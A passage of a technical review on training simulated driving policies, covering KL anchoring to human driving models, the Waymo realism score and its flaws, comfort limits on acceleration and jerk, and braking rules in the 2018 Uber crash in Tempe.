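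They then froze τ and trained a new policy π by self-play in the same 200 scenes. A car earns 1 point for coming within 2 metres of the place where its recorded counterpart ended up, and nothing otherwise. If it collides or leaves the road, the simulator removes it. Training minimises

(1 − λ) · PPO loss + λ · KL(τ ‖ π), with λ = 0.06.

The KL penalty applies in every state that π visits, even far from any recording. The table gives results for 10,000 new scenes.

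| Measure | PPO alone | PPO with the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached, self-play | 85.7% | 86.7% |
| Collision, self-play | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Goal reached, human replay | 67.4% | 76.3% |
| Collision, human replay | 27.3% | 14.7% |
| Left the road, human replay | 7.0% | 9.3% |

The two policies drove about equally well among copies of themselves, but the anchored policy had about half as many collisions among replayed human drivers. The difference in the training scenes was greatest where paths crossed. The unanchored cars collided in 40% to 65% of those cases, while the anchored cars' collision rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points higher than in self-play.

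Both policies earned similar returns during training, so this difference did not show in the rewards. It did show in the KL divergence, which kept growing throughout training without the anchor and stayed small with it.

The reference policy drove poorly. In human replay, it reached only 44% of its goals in the new scenes and left the road in 19% of cases. Reinforcement learning corrected much of this, so an anchor can improve a policy that already drives better than the anchor.

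### Why a likelihood reward narrows behaviour

*SPACeR*, by Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), uses a much stronger model of human driving. The model picks each road user's next movement from a list of 200 short motions, much as a language model picks the next word. It learned from about 500,000 scenes and observes all the road users in a scene at once. The policy it guides has about a fiftieth as many parameters and observes only what is within 50 metres. Both pick from the same 200 motions, so the probabilities they assign to each motion can be compared directly.

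The human model enters training twice. At each step the reward is

r = r_task + α · log τ(a | s),

where r_task covers goals, collisions and leaving the road, and the second term is the log-probability that the human model gives to the chosen action. Training then maximises the usual PPO objective minus β · KL(π ‖ τ).

The likelihood reward favours the most common action, even when people often choose another. Suppose that 60% of drivers pass a parked van at once and 40% let an oncoming car through first. A policy that always passes at once earns

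ln 0.6 = −0.51.

A policy that matches the human drivers earns, on average,

0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4 = −0.67.

The policy that never waits gets the higher reward, although it has dropped something that two drivers in five do.

The KL penalty removes this bias because it also contains the policy's entropy H(π), which measures how varied its actions are:

KL(π ‖ τ) = −(average log-likelihood) − H(π).

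A policy that always passes has no entropy, so its divergence is 0.51. The matching policy has an entropy of 0.67, which cancels its lower likelihood and gives a divergence of zero. In a single state, the KL penalty is therefore equivalent to a likelihood reward plus an equally weighted reward for variety. If a designer used a likelihood reward and the KL penalty with the same weight, the best policy would pass 69% of the time, which is between the human rate and always passing.

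With the likelihood reward alone, the average log-likelihood rose steadily during training while entropy fell. With the KL penalty alone, log-likelihood also rose, but the divergence stayed stable and entropy remained higher.

Chang and colleagues then measured realism with a Waymo score that compares simulated driving with recordings. The table also gives the average distance between the recorded positions and those in the closest of 32 simulated drives.

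| Training signals | Realism | Distance from recording |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 m |
| Goal reward and likelihood | 0.69 | 21.1 m |
| Goal reward and KL | 0.73 | 4.1 m |
| Collision and off-road penalties, and KL | 0.74 | 4.7 m |
| The same penalties, KL and likelihood | 0.74 | 4.7 m |

The drop from 0.70 to 0.69 is too small to show that the likelihood reward does harm, since scores for the task reward alone vary by about 0.01. But the likelihood reward clearly didn't help, whereas the KL penalty did. It slightly raised realism when the cars always took their most probable action, and lowered realism when they sampled from their five most probable actions. One would expect this pattern from a policy that has learned little beyond the most common behaviour.

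Besides reducing variety, a log-probability reward may encourage the car to hurry. A log-probability is never positive, so each further step usually lowers the return. If arriving ends the drive, the car can limit the loss by arriving sooner, which might explain the larger distance from the recordings. The KL penalty is a separate term outside the return, so it doesn't create this incentive.

### Two directions of KL divergence

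The KL divergence changes when the two policies swap places. Cornelisse and Vinitsky use the forward direction, and *SPACeR* uses the reverse:

forward: KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) · ln( τ(a) / π(a) )

reverse: KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) )

The forward version weights each action by how often the human model takes it, so it is large when the policy neglects something people often do. The reverse version weights actions by how often the policy takes them, so it is large when the policy does something people hardly ever do. For the parked van, the values are:

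| Policy | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in 60% of cases and waits in 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Passes in 99% and waits in 1% | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| Swerves onto the pavement in 10%, otherwise as people do | 0.10 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the human model is assumed to give swerving a probability of 1 in 10,000. The forward penalty is very small for the swerve but large for the policy that almost never waits. The reverse penalty is larger for the swerve. A designer who uses the forward direction therefore relies more on the task reward to rule out behaviour that no human would show.

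The reverse direction can also become unstable if the human model gives an action almost zero probability. In *SPACeR*, Chang and colleagues had to set a floor of 10⁻²⁰ on the reference probabilities when they ran human-regularised PPO with its original actions. Even with that floor, the logarithm adds 46 to the divergence whenever the policy takes such an action.

No experiment with these systems isolates the effect of the KL direction. Chang and colleagues tried both directions for their version of human-regularised PPO, reported the better result, and say that the choice did not change their main conclusions. That version scored 0.716 for realism, compared with 0.710 for plain PPO and 0.741 for SPACeR. The quality of the human model may explain more of the difference. With the simpler model, training became unstable at KL weights above 0.01, while the stronger model still worked with a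 weight of 1.

However, a moderately good human model can be enough. The self-play policy reached 0.732 with a reference model that had only 300,000 parameters and itself scored 0.636. The penalty was essential for pedestrians and cyclists, and realism fell from 0.729 to 0.607 without it.

### How Waymo scores realism

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, introduced the realism score, usually called WOSAC after the challenge. It starts from a recorded scene and has the policy simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. For each road user, a program collects measurements such as speed from all the simulations and sorts them into a histogram. It then looks up how probable the recorded values are under that histogram. If p_t is the probability of the value recorded at step t, the result for one measurement is

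m = exp( average of ln p_t over all steps ).

The total is a weighted average of these results. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the weights for 2025:

| Group | Measurements and weights |
|---|---|
| Motion, 20% | speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration, 5% each |
| Interaction, 45% | collisions 25%, distance to the nearest object 10%, time to collision 10% |
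| Map, 35% | leaving the road 25%, distance to the road edge 5%, red lights 5% |

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) likens the motion group to the comfort measures in nuPlan. But the score has no term for jerk, and acceleration makes up only a twentieth of it, so a policy can score well while giving passengers a rough ride.

Even a perfect copy of the recording scores below 1, because the histogram pools all the time steps. Suppose the recorded car drives slowly for 60% of the eight seconds and fast for the rest. Thirty-two exact copies produce a 60/40 histogram, so the speed score is exp(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4) = 0.51. With the original weights, exact copies of the recordings scored 0.722 overall.

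The score rewards variety as well as accuracy. Montali and colleagues found that a model scored 11% better when it produced 32 different futures than when it repeated its most likely one 32 times. A policy that has lost its variety because it was trained with a likelihood reward will therefore have a hard time scoring well.

### Credit for repeating errors in the logs

The score rewards similarity to the recordings, including their errors. Sensors sometimes misplace a car so that it appears to overlap another or stand on the kerb. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse counted apparent collisions in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and off-road events in 16.3%, and says the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors. If the log contains a false collision, a policy scores higher for colliding than for driving safely.

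Cornelisse measured the effect with two hypothetical policies, one that copies the recordings exactly and one that copies them but never collides or leaves the road. The exact copy scored 0.82. The error-free one scored 0.72, which would have ranked it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The error rates above can explain only about half of that 0.10 drop, since 25% of 4.2% plus 25% of 16.3% is about 0.05. Those rates cover only a less noisy subset of road users, so errors among the others may account for the rest.

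The score also does not measure how often a car collides within one simulation. In another of Cornelisse's tests, adding one collision to each of the 32 simulations lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding a collision at every step of a single simulation barely changed it.

*SPACeR* adds a case in which the recording is correct but too narrow a standard. The recorded driver turned into a car park, while the simulated car continued straight on. The simulated car got a low map score, although it never touched the kerb or left the road.

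For these reasons, *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) uses the score to complement a direct check that scenes are physically valid. Small differences in the score call for particular caution, because the error-free copy lost 0.10 by avoiding errors, while the eight leading methods that Pei and colleagues list all fall between 0.781 and 0.786. The improvement from 0.70 to 0.73 in SPACeR is easier to trust because the average distance from the recordings also shrank by more than two-thirds.

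### Spiced self-play

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (June 2026), returns to the small anchor but trains for much longer. The 2024 system trained for 140 million simulated steps. With a faster simulator, the new system trained for 20 billion, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. Cornelisse and colleagues call the method spiced self-play because a little human data, like a pinch of spice, changes the result.

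The training steps are almost the same as before. The team fitted an anchor to between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving by the people at the wheel of Waymo's cars, froze it, and trained a policy from scratch on

PPO loss + λ · KL(τ ‖ π), with λ = 0.075.

The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. It has no terms for comfort, speed or lane position, so everything else about how people drive has to come from the anchor.

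In the tests, the policy controlled one car in each of 10,000 new scenes, and all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as at-fault if the other road user was in front of the car and the car was moving towards it.

| Result in human replay | No anchor | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
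| All collisions | 2.7% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Reached the goal without either | 96.7% | 94.1% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of driving data, at-fault collisions fell by two-thirds. A strong imitation model trained on the same 30 minutes had an at-fault collision rate of 12.5%, compared with 1.6% for one trained on the full dataset of about 52 days of driving.

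However, the 30-minute figure leaves out some of the human data. Self-play took its maps, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, containing about 125 hours of driving in total. These scenes mattered a great deal, as the at-fault rate was 14% with the 30-minute anchor but only 10 scenes for self-play.

The anchor also made collisions less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much the car's velocity changed on impact, a common predictor of injury. In their formula, two equally heavy cars closing at 10 metres per second each change velocity by 5.5 metres per second. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when the change exceeds 15 mph (6.7 metres per second). Without the anchor, 23.3% of at-fault collisions exceeded that threshold. With it, 2.0% did, or about one collision out of roughly sixty. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second.

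### Why unanchored cars rush

Without the anchor, drives lasted 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds. With it they lasted 64. The reward never mentions speed, but the discount factor of 0.99 makes an early arrival worth more:

after 38 steps: 0.99³⁸ = 0.68

after 64 steps: 0.99⁶⁴ = 0.53

The car gains 0.15 points by arriving sooner, and it may take risks to do so. Suppose that rushing sometimes causes a crash halfway, after 19 steps, and that the crash ends the drive. The penalty is then worth 0.99¹⁹ = 0.83 points. If p is the added risk of a crash, rushing has the higher return as long as

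0.68 · (1 − p) − 0.83 · p > 0.53,

which holds for any p below about 10%. With a discount factor of 0.999 the limit would be about 1.3%, and without discounting the car would have no reason to accept any added risk. A human driver wants to arrive in reasonable time but rarely tries to save every tenth of a second.

Each step of delay lowers the value of the goal by only 1%, so even a weak pull towards human speeds can outweigh the discount. The cars' average distances from the recorded drivers fit this account. Without the anchor, the error was 13.3 metres along the direction of travel and 2.4 metres across it. With the anchor, it fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The unanchored cars mostly took the right route but were far ahead of the recorded drivers.

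Removing the goal reward also stops the policy from rushing. In SPACeR's ablation, the version with KL and penalties but no goal reward had slightly higher realism than the one with KL and a goal reward. Staying close to the human model already keeps traffic moving, so the policy needs no extra reward for driving forward.

### What the anchor costs

The share of cars that left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. This offset most of the gain from fewer collisions, and the share of drives without either failure rose only from 96.7% to 96.8%. With 10 minutes of data, that share fell to 94.1%, so keeping a policy close to a poor human driving model can make driving worse overall.

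Some of these errors may come from the data. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the recorded drives through their simulator, using the coarse set of actions available to the policy, the car left the road in 1.2% of cases, about as often as it did under the anchored policies. In the 2024 system, too, the off-road rate rose with the weight of the anchor.

The forward direction of the KL divergence, which spiced self-play uses, may add to the problem. If the anchor gives a 5% chance to an action that takes the car over the kerb, and the policy lowers this to 0.1%, the forward divergence is 0.15 and the reverse divergence is 0.05. The forward direction therefore penalises the policy three times as much for dropping this human mistake, though nobody has tested whether using the reverse direction would keep more cars on the road.

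The Waymo realism score rose from 0.680 without an anchor to 0.725 with an anchor trained on 30 minutes of data, then stayed flat up to 30 hours. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the anchor limits the score. But the anchor improved a lot over that range. When it drove by itself in human replay, it completed 37% of the scenes without a failure after training on 30 minutes of data and 67% after 30 hours. SPACeR's realism also stayed near 0.73 with reference models of very different quality. Something else may therefore limit realism, perhaps the goal reward or the weight of the anchor.

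Imitation models still score higher on realism. The one trained on 52 days of data reached 0.755 in the same test, and in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* a model of the same family came close to the score of the recordings. That second model had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the anchored policy, so realism and safety need to be measured separately.

Anchoring also cannot produce habits that depend on things the policy does not observe. In spiced self-play, the policy observes its own state, up to 31 nearby road users, and the lanes, lines and edges of the road. It does not observe traffic lights or signs, so it cannot learn to stop for them, even if the recorded drivers did. Videos show the anchored cars yielding at intersections and keeping larger gaps, but Cornelisse and colleagues did not count how often the cars respected right of way.

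### Replayed drivers as stand-ins for people

All three systems aim to drive compatibly with humans, but the tests replay recorded human drivers, who cannot react. Montali and colleagues warn that replay therefore greatly overstates how aggressive real drivers are. Some of the unanchored policy's crashes would probably not happen on a real street, because the other driver would give way, though that driver might be angry.

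Replay can also be unfair to cautious cars, because replayed cars may hit them from behind. With the 30-minute anchor, at-fault collisions fell by 1.4 percentage points but all collisions fell by only 0.7, so collisions not counted as the car's fault must have risen, from 0.6% to 1.3%. A car hit from behind is not counted as at fault, whether it was driving cautiously or had just cut in sharply.

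Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against recorded traffic, and these policies learned to avoid road users that never react. Their at-fault collision rates were only 0.2% to 0.3% in human replay, lower than those of any self-play policy, but rose to 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of the same policy drove all the cars.

The anchor's results are less favourable in tests with reacting traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues used the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths to compare replayed traffic with cars driven by IDM.

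| At-fault collisions in the 200 scenes | No anchor | 30-minute anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Human replay, 50,000 training scenes | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| IDM traffic, 50,000 training scenes | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Human replay, 10,000 training scenes | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| IDM traffic, 10,000 training scenes | 3.2% | 3.5% |

In replay, the anchor removed almost half of the at-fault collisions. In IDM traffic, it removed about a quarter with the larger set of training scenes and none with the smaller one. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.4 points, so the benefit in IDM traffic is doubtful. But IDM cars are no better than replayed ones as a substitute for human drivers, because they are overly accommodating, according to Montali and colleagues. Real drivers are probably more accommodating than replayed cars and less so than IDM cars.

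Chang and colleagues propose using SPACeR's cars as the traffic in tests of driving programs. They scored 38 programs in replayed traffic, in traffic driven by an imitation model and in SPACeR's traffic. The SPACeR scores correlated less with the replay scores than the imitation model scores did. They take this as a sign that SPACeR's cars react more realistically, but erratic traffic would also lower the correlation. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest a more direct test, in which people drive alongside the policy in virtual reality. They note that only driving on real roads can settle whether a policy is compatible with human drivers.

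## Comfort as a penalty or as a hard limit on acceleration and jerk

A model of human driving makes violent manoeuvres unlikely, but a policy can still choose one if the reward is high enough. A designer can rule them out by capping the car's acceleration and jerk. Research on what passengers tolerate is the obvious source for these caps.

### Passengers with their eyes closed

*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reports how uncomfortable 23 people found short pulses of acceleration in a moving driving simulator in Delft. Each person felt 136 pulses, which pushed the seat forward, backward or sideways and then brought it to rest. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³. Participants kept their eyes closed and gave each pulse a number for discomfort. Afterwards they said which numbers meant "excellent",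 "terrible" and five grades in between.

The table gives the highest peak acceleration for each grade, in metres per second squared, for smooth pulses with a jerk of 8.

| Grade | Forward | Backward, as in braking | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
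| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| Terrible | above 2.12 | above 2.02 | above 1.87 |

Acceleration was by far the best predictor of discomfort. An extra metre per second squared of forward acceleration made a pulse about 2.3 grades less comfortable. Contrary to what most reward designers assume, higher jerk made pulses slightly more comfortable, by about 0.7 grades on average when it rose from 1 to 15.

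The likely reason is that, at a given peak acceleration, a pulse with twice the jerk lasts half as long. Some participants said the sharpest pulses were over too quickly to bother them, while others disliked the kick. In the individual analyses, higher jerk reduced discomfort for 12 people and increased it for 6.

These results do not justify ignoring jerk. The experiment tested jerk only up to 15 metres per second cubed and left out abrupt, block-shaped braking, and de Winkel and colleagues say they cannot rule out that higher jerk makes discomfort worse. An older study of lane changes, *Control Method of Autonomous Vehicle Considering Compatibility of Riding Comfort*, found that comfort depended more on jerk than on acceleration. But the Delft results count against rewards that penalise jerk and not acceleration, such as the one used for the 2019 car-following controller.

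### Five numbers for a driving style

Bae, Moon and colleagues used such evidence to specify how a car should drive. Their Occupant's Preference Metric, from *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (2020), describes the ride a passenger prefers by setting separate limits on forward acceleration, braking, lateral acceleration, longitudinal jerk and lateral jerk.

The strictest profile comes from public transport, where a standing passenger can lose balance. *Toward a Comfortable Driving Experience for a Self-Driving Shuttle Bus* (Bae, Moon and Seo, 2019) uses 0.9 m/s² for acceleration in every direction and 0.6 m/s³ for jerk. The normal profile uses thresholds for seated passengers, and the aggressive profile uses the extremes observed in human driving.

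A designer can't simply pick the gentlest profile. At the shuttle's limit of 0.9 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs at least 125 metres to stop, so it would hit the parked van 60 metres ahead. Bae and colleagues treated their limits as soft constraints on the planned path, so the planner could exceed them if necessary.

### What the thresholds miss

The Delft grades are harsh by the standards of ordinary traffic. The early stop behind the van, at 1.9 m/s², would count as "very bad". Yet de Winkel and colleagues found that 1% of accelerations in their own recordings of city driving exceeded 2.2 m/s², and an international standard for adaptive cruise control permits braking at 3.5 to 5 m/s², depending on speed. Participants said that not knowing what was coming was itself unpleasant, but a passenger who sees the van would expect the car to brake. The grades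 are therefore better for comparing two motions than for setting an absolute limit.

The simulator could also move only about half a metre either way, so nobody in the experiment felt anything like eight seconds of steady braking. A pulse at the edge of "so-so" lasted about a second and reached less than 0.4 metres per second.

A jerk threshold also depends on how the researchers smoothed their data. If a car's deceleration rises by 3 metres per second squared within a tenth of a second, the jerk is 30 metres per second cubed over that interval, but only 3 when averaged over a full second. In a Swedish rail study that de Winkel and colleagues cite, the threshold for lateral jerk was 0.4 to 0.6 with one filter, depending on the share of passengers who had to report discomfort, and 1.18 with another. A designer who copies a limit from smoothed recordings into a simulator with 0.1-second steps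 is applying it to a different quantity.

These limits don't prevent motion sickness, because it builds up over a long ride. People are most susceptible to slow oscillations of about 0.1 to 0.5 hertz, or one every two to ten seconds. Suppose a car in heavy traffic speeds up and slows down every five seconds, with a peak acceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared. Its peak jerk is about 0.5 metres per second cubed, so it stays within even the shuttle's limits at every step, but an hour of this could still make a passenger ill. A penalty on jerk at each step would also be too small to discourage this motion much. The reward would need a term that covers minutes of driving and gives more weight to slow oscillations.

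### Escapes that only a simulator permits

Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, used the Occupant's Preference Metric as a hard limit on what a policy can do. They worked in PufferDrive, the simulator the Tartu researchers also used. In its standard version, the policy chooses from a fixed grid of 7 accelerations and 13 steering commands ten times per second. Accelerations range from −4 to 4 metres per second squared, according to Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide*, so a car can go from full braking to full throttle in one step, with a jerk of 80 metres per second cubed.

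Steering allows even higher jerk. Lateral acceleration is v² · tan(δ)/L, where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and L the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. With a wheelbase of 3 metres and a speed of 15 metres per second, turning the wheels two degrees from straight ahead produces a lateral acceleration of 2.6 metres per second squared. If that happens within one step of 0.1 seconds, the lateral jerk is 26 metres per second cubed.

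A reward for reaching a goal and avoiding collisions does not discourage such moves. Braking early delays the car's arrival, and a violent last-moment swerve avoids the collision just as well. Policies trained without limits exceeded even the aggressive profile's limits in far more than a quarter of their steps, most often in lateral jerk. At worst, jerk reached about 46 times the limit. The violations tended to occur just before sharp turns and narrow gaps.

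Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore argue that low collision rates in such simulators partly reflect how freely the simulator lets the car maneuver. A real car could not reproduce many of the evasive maneuvers, and no passenger would accept them.

### Computing the allowed actions

Their remedy recomputes the available actions at every step, so that the policy can only choose ones that keep the car within the profile. It first calculates the permitted range of acceleration. If the car is braking at 1 metre per second squared and the jerk limit is 5 metres per second cubed, the next acceleration must lie between −1.5 and −0.5, and also within the acceleration limits. It calculates a range for lateral acceleration in the same way.

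The difficulty is that lateral acceleration depends on both choices. After the step it is

a_lat = v′ · v · tan(δ′) / L,

where v′ is the new speed, set by the acceleration, and δ′ is the new wheel angle, set by the steering rate. A car that brakes can steer more sharply than one that speeds up. But once the steering rate is fixed, everything except v′ is known, and a_lat is proportional to v′. A simple division then gives the permitted speeds, and so the permitted accelerations.

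The program does this for 17 steering rates around the previous one. It then looks for the largest rectangle of accelerations and steering rates in which every combination is allowed. The rectangle leaves out some allowed combinations, but it lets the policy choose acceleration and steering rate independently. If the previous action is still allowed, the rectangle must contain it.

Finally, the program spreads the 7 × 13 grid over this rectangle. The outermost commands lie on the rectangle's edges, and the middle command normally repeats the previous action. The same command can therefore produce different actions at different moments, so the policy also receives the rectangle's edges and the previous action as inputs.

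### Thirteen steering commands that become three

A simpler method keeps the fixed grid and clips any command outside the rectangle to its nearest edge. This works at low speed, but the permitted steering range shrinks with the square of the speed, so the fixed commands soon lie outside it.

Suppose the 13 steering rates are evenly spaced between −1 and 1 radian per second, or 9.5 degrees per second apart. The car drives straight ahead at constant speed, has a wheelbase of 3 metres, and must keep lateral jerk below 5 metres per second cubed.

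| Speed | Permitted steering rate | Different commands left after clipping | Spacing if all 13 are spread over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | ±34°/s | 9 | 5.7°/s |
| 25 km/h | ±18°/s | 5 | 3.0°/s |
| 36 km/h | ±8.6°/s | 3 | 1.4°/s |
| 54 km/h | ±3.8°/s | 3 | 0.6°/s |

At 54 km/h, six of the clipped commands turn the wheels left at the maximum rate, six turn them right at the same rate, and one holds them still. Even a tiny correction within the lane therefore produces the highest jerk the profile permits. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this loss of precision "grid collapse". The adaptive grid avoids it because its commands move closer together as the range shrinks.

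### More than three times as many collisions

Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained each version with PPO for 2 billion steps on 80,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using three random seeds. They tested each version on 10,000 new scenes, each 9.1 seconds long, in which the policy drove all the vehicles. The versions that control jerk output a jerk value, which the simulator converts into acceleration.

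| Version | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits, fixed grid | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| No comfort profile, jerk control | 97.68% | 1.16% | 0.53% |
| Aggressive profile, jerk control | 96.39% | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| Aggressive profile, clipped grid | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Aggressive profile, adaptive grid | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Normal profile, jerk control | 92.32% | 2.39% | 1.27% |
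| Normal profile, clipped grid | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Normal profile, adaptive grid | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Clipping and the adaptive grid nearly eliminated violations of the limits. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that enforcing the limits reduces performance only slightly, because the share of cars that reached their goal fell by only about two percentage points.

That reading understates the harm. With the adaptive grid, collisions rose from 0.48% to 1.65% under the aggressive profile, more than three times as many, and to 2.27% under the normal profile, almost five times as many. Road departures rose by similar factors. The simulator removes a car when it collides, leaves the road or arrives, so these outcomes can be added. Collisions and road departures make up 1.63 of the 1.85 points lost under the aggressive profile, and hardly any of the loss comes from cars that were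 merely late.

Under the normal profile, another 4.2% of cars failed to reach their goal, but here only about a quarter of the additional failures were collisions or road departures. The rest ran out of time, which is a more acceptable consequence of a gentle ride.

The strongest defence of the limits is that the 0.48% collision rate without them was unrealistic. If a car avoids a crash by using 46 times the permitted jerk, the simulator should arguably have counted a crash. But the unlimited policy could brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, less than half of what a good car manages on a dry road. Some of its escapes may therefore have been harsh but physically possible, and a passenger would want the car to make those.

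The study cannot show how many there were, because it has no version limited only by tyre grip and the speed of the brakes and steering. Comparing such a version with the adaptive one would show what is lost by limiting the car for comfort. The extremes observed in human driving also do not establish what a car should be able to do in an emergency, since few recorded drives contain one.

The adaptive grid's advantage over clipping was also small. With the grid, more cars reached their goals and fewer left the road. Under the aggressive profile, the difference in collisions was within the variation between runs, and under the normal profile clipping had fewer collisions. At ten decisions per second, a policy may approximate fine steering by alternating between coarse commands. The adaptive policy differed more clearly from jerk control on a slalom that Rothenhäusler and colleagues built with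 their scene editor, where jerk control left the route and missed goals that the adaptive policy reached.

### Limits without a preference for gentle driving

Under a hard limit, all acceleration and jerk values within the limit count as equally good. With the adaptive grid, the policy spent about 74% of its steps above the normal limits for longitudinal acceleration but within the aggressive ones, and roughly half its steps in the corresponding range for jerk. Rothenhäusler and colleagues present this as evidence that the policy did not become timid. It also means that a passenger would have had a rough ride with almost no recorded violations. These figures are hard to reconcile with their remark that the constraint rarely binds.

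A penalty, by contrast, favours gentle driving at all times but still lets the policy exceed a comfort threshold when something more important requires it. In the GIGAFLOW example of an obstacle 30 metres ahead, a car with the safe weights brakes at 5 metres per second squared despite the penalty, because a crash would reduce its reward more. With a hard limit of 3, it would hit the obstacle whatever the reward.

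Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that the penalty has a weakness too, because a policy will perform a violent manoeuvre whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, even if the gain is only a slightly earlier arrival. They regard limits and penalties as complementary, with the limit ruling out unacceptable motion and the reward shaping the driving style within that limit.

They did not test this combination or train a policy with a substantial comfort penalty for comparison. Emerge Lab lists a small "jerk penalty" in PufferDrive's default reward, but its formula multiplies 0.0002 by acceleration rather than jerk. At full braking it would subtract 0.0008 points per step, or 0.07 over a whole drive, while a collision subtracts 1, so it would have had little effect even if it was switched on. A fair comparison would train policies without hard limits at several penalty weights and plot their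 collisions against their comfort violations. Without that comparison, we don't know whether a well-chosen penalty would have kept most of the comfort with fewer crashes.

### Braking limits in the Tempe crash

Limits on braking and jerk played a part in a fatal crash on 18 March 2018, when an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a public road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, described the software's rules for handling emergencies. Engineers had written these rules by hand, so they were not reward terms or part of a learned policy.

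The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator at this point. If it still predicted a collision after that second, the car braked up to its limits only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually.

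With a jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) then takes about 42 metres to stop, compared with 29 metres if the brakes acted instantly. An obstacle that appeared closer than 42 metres, with no room to steer around it, therefore counted as an emergency, and the car covered another 20 metres during the one-second suppression. A collision that was unavoidable within the limits before that second would still be unavoidable after it unless the other road user moved out of the way, so the rule left most real emergencies to the operator.

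Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the suppression because the software, still under development, sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, which could have led to extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Sudden braking also carries risks. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's cars in automated mode. In 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the report does not link these to false alarms.

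Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the board's preliminary findings, in which Uber explained that it had disabled emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior." The article also quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who suggested that cautious software brakes unnecessarily more often and makes the ride less comfortable. Passenger comfort is a plausible motive, but it is Lee's interpretation and not one of the stated reasons.

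The limits mattered only in the last 1.2 seconds before the impact. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, discarded her previous positions each time, and did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, and the suppression delayed its response by one second. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

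Removing only the suppression would not have helped much, because of the jerk limit. The car was about 22 metres away when it detected the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking at once within the original limits would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 30 mph. With a jerk limit of 20 and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph (35 km/h).

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in an error-prone system. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In a British reconstruction of the crash using a dummy, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably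 before hitting it.

After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20, and let the car brake even when braking could not prevent a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. The adaptive grid has no provision for emergencies. A designer could add one by widening the profile when a collision is imminent, but the car would then need a hazard detector reliable enough to trigger the change.

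## Benchmark scores used as rewards

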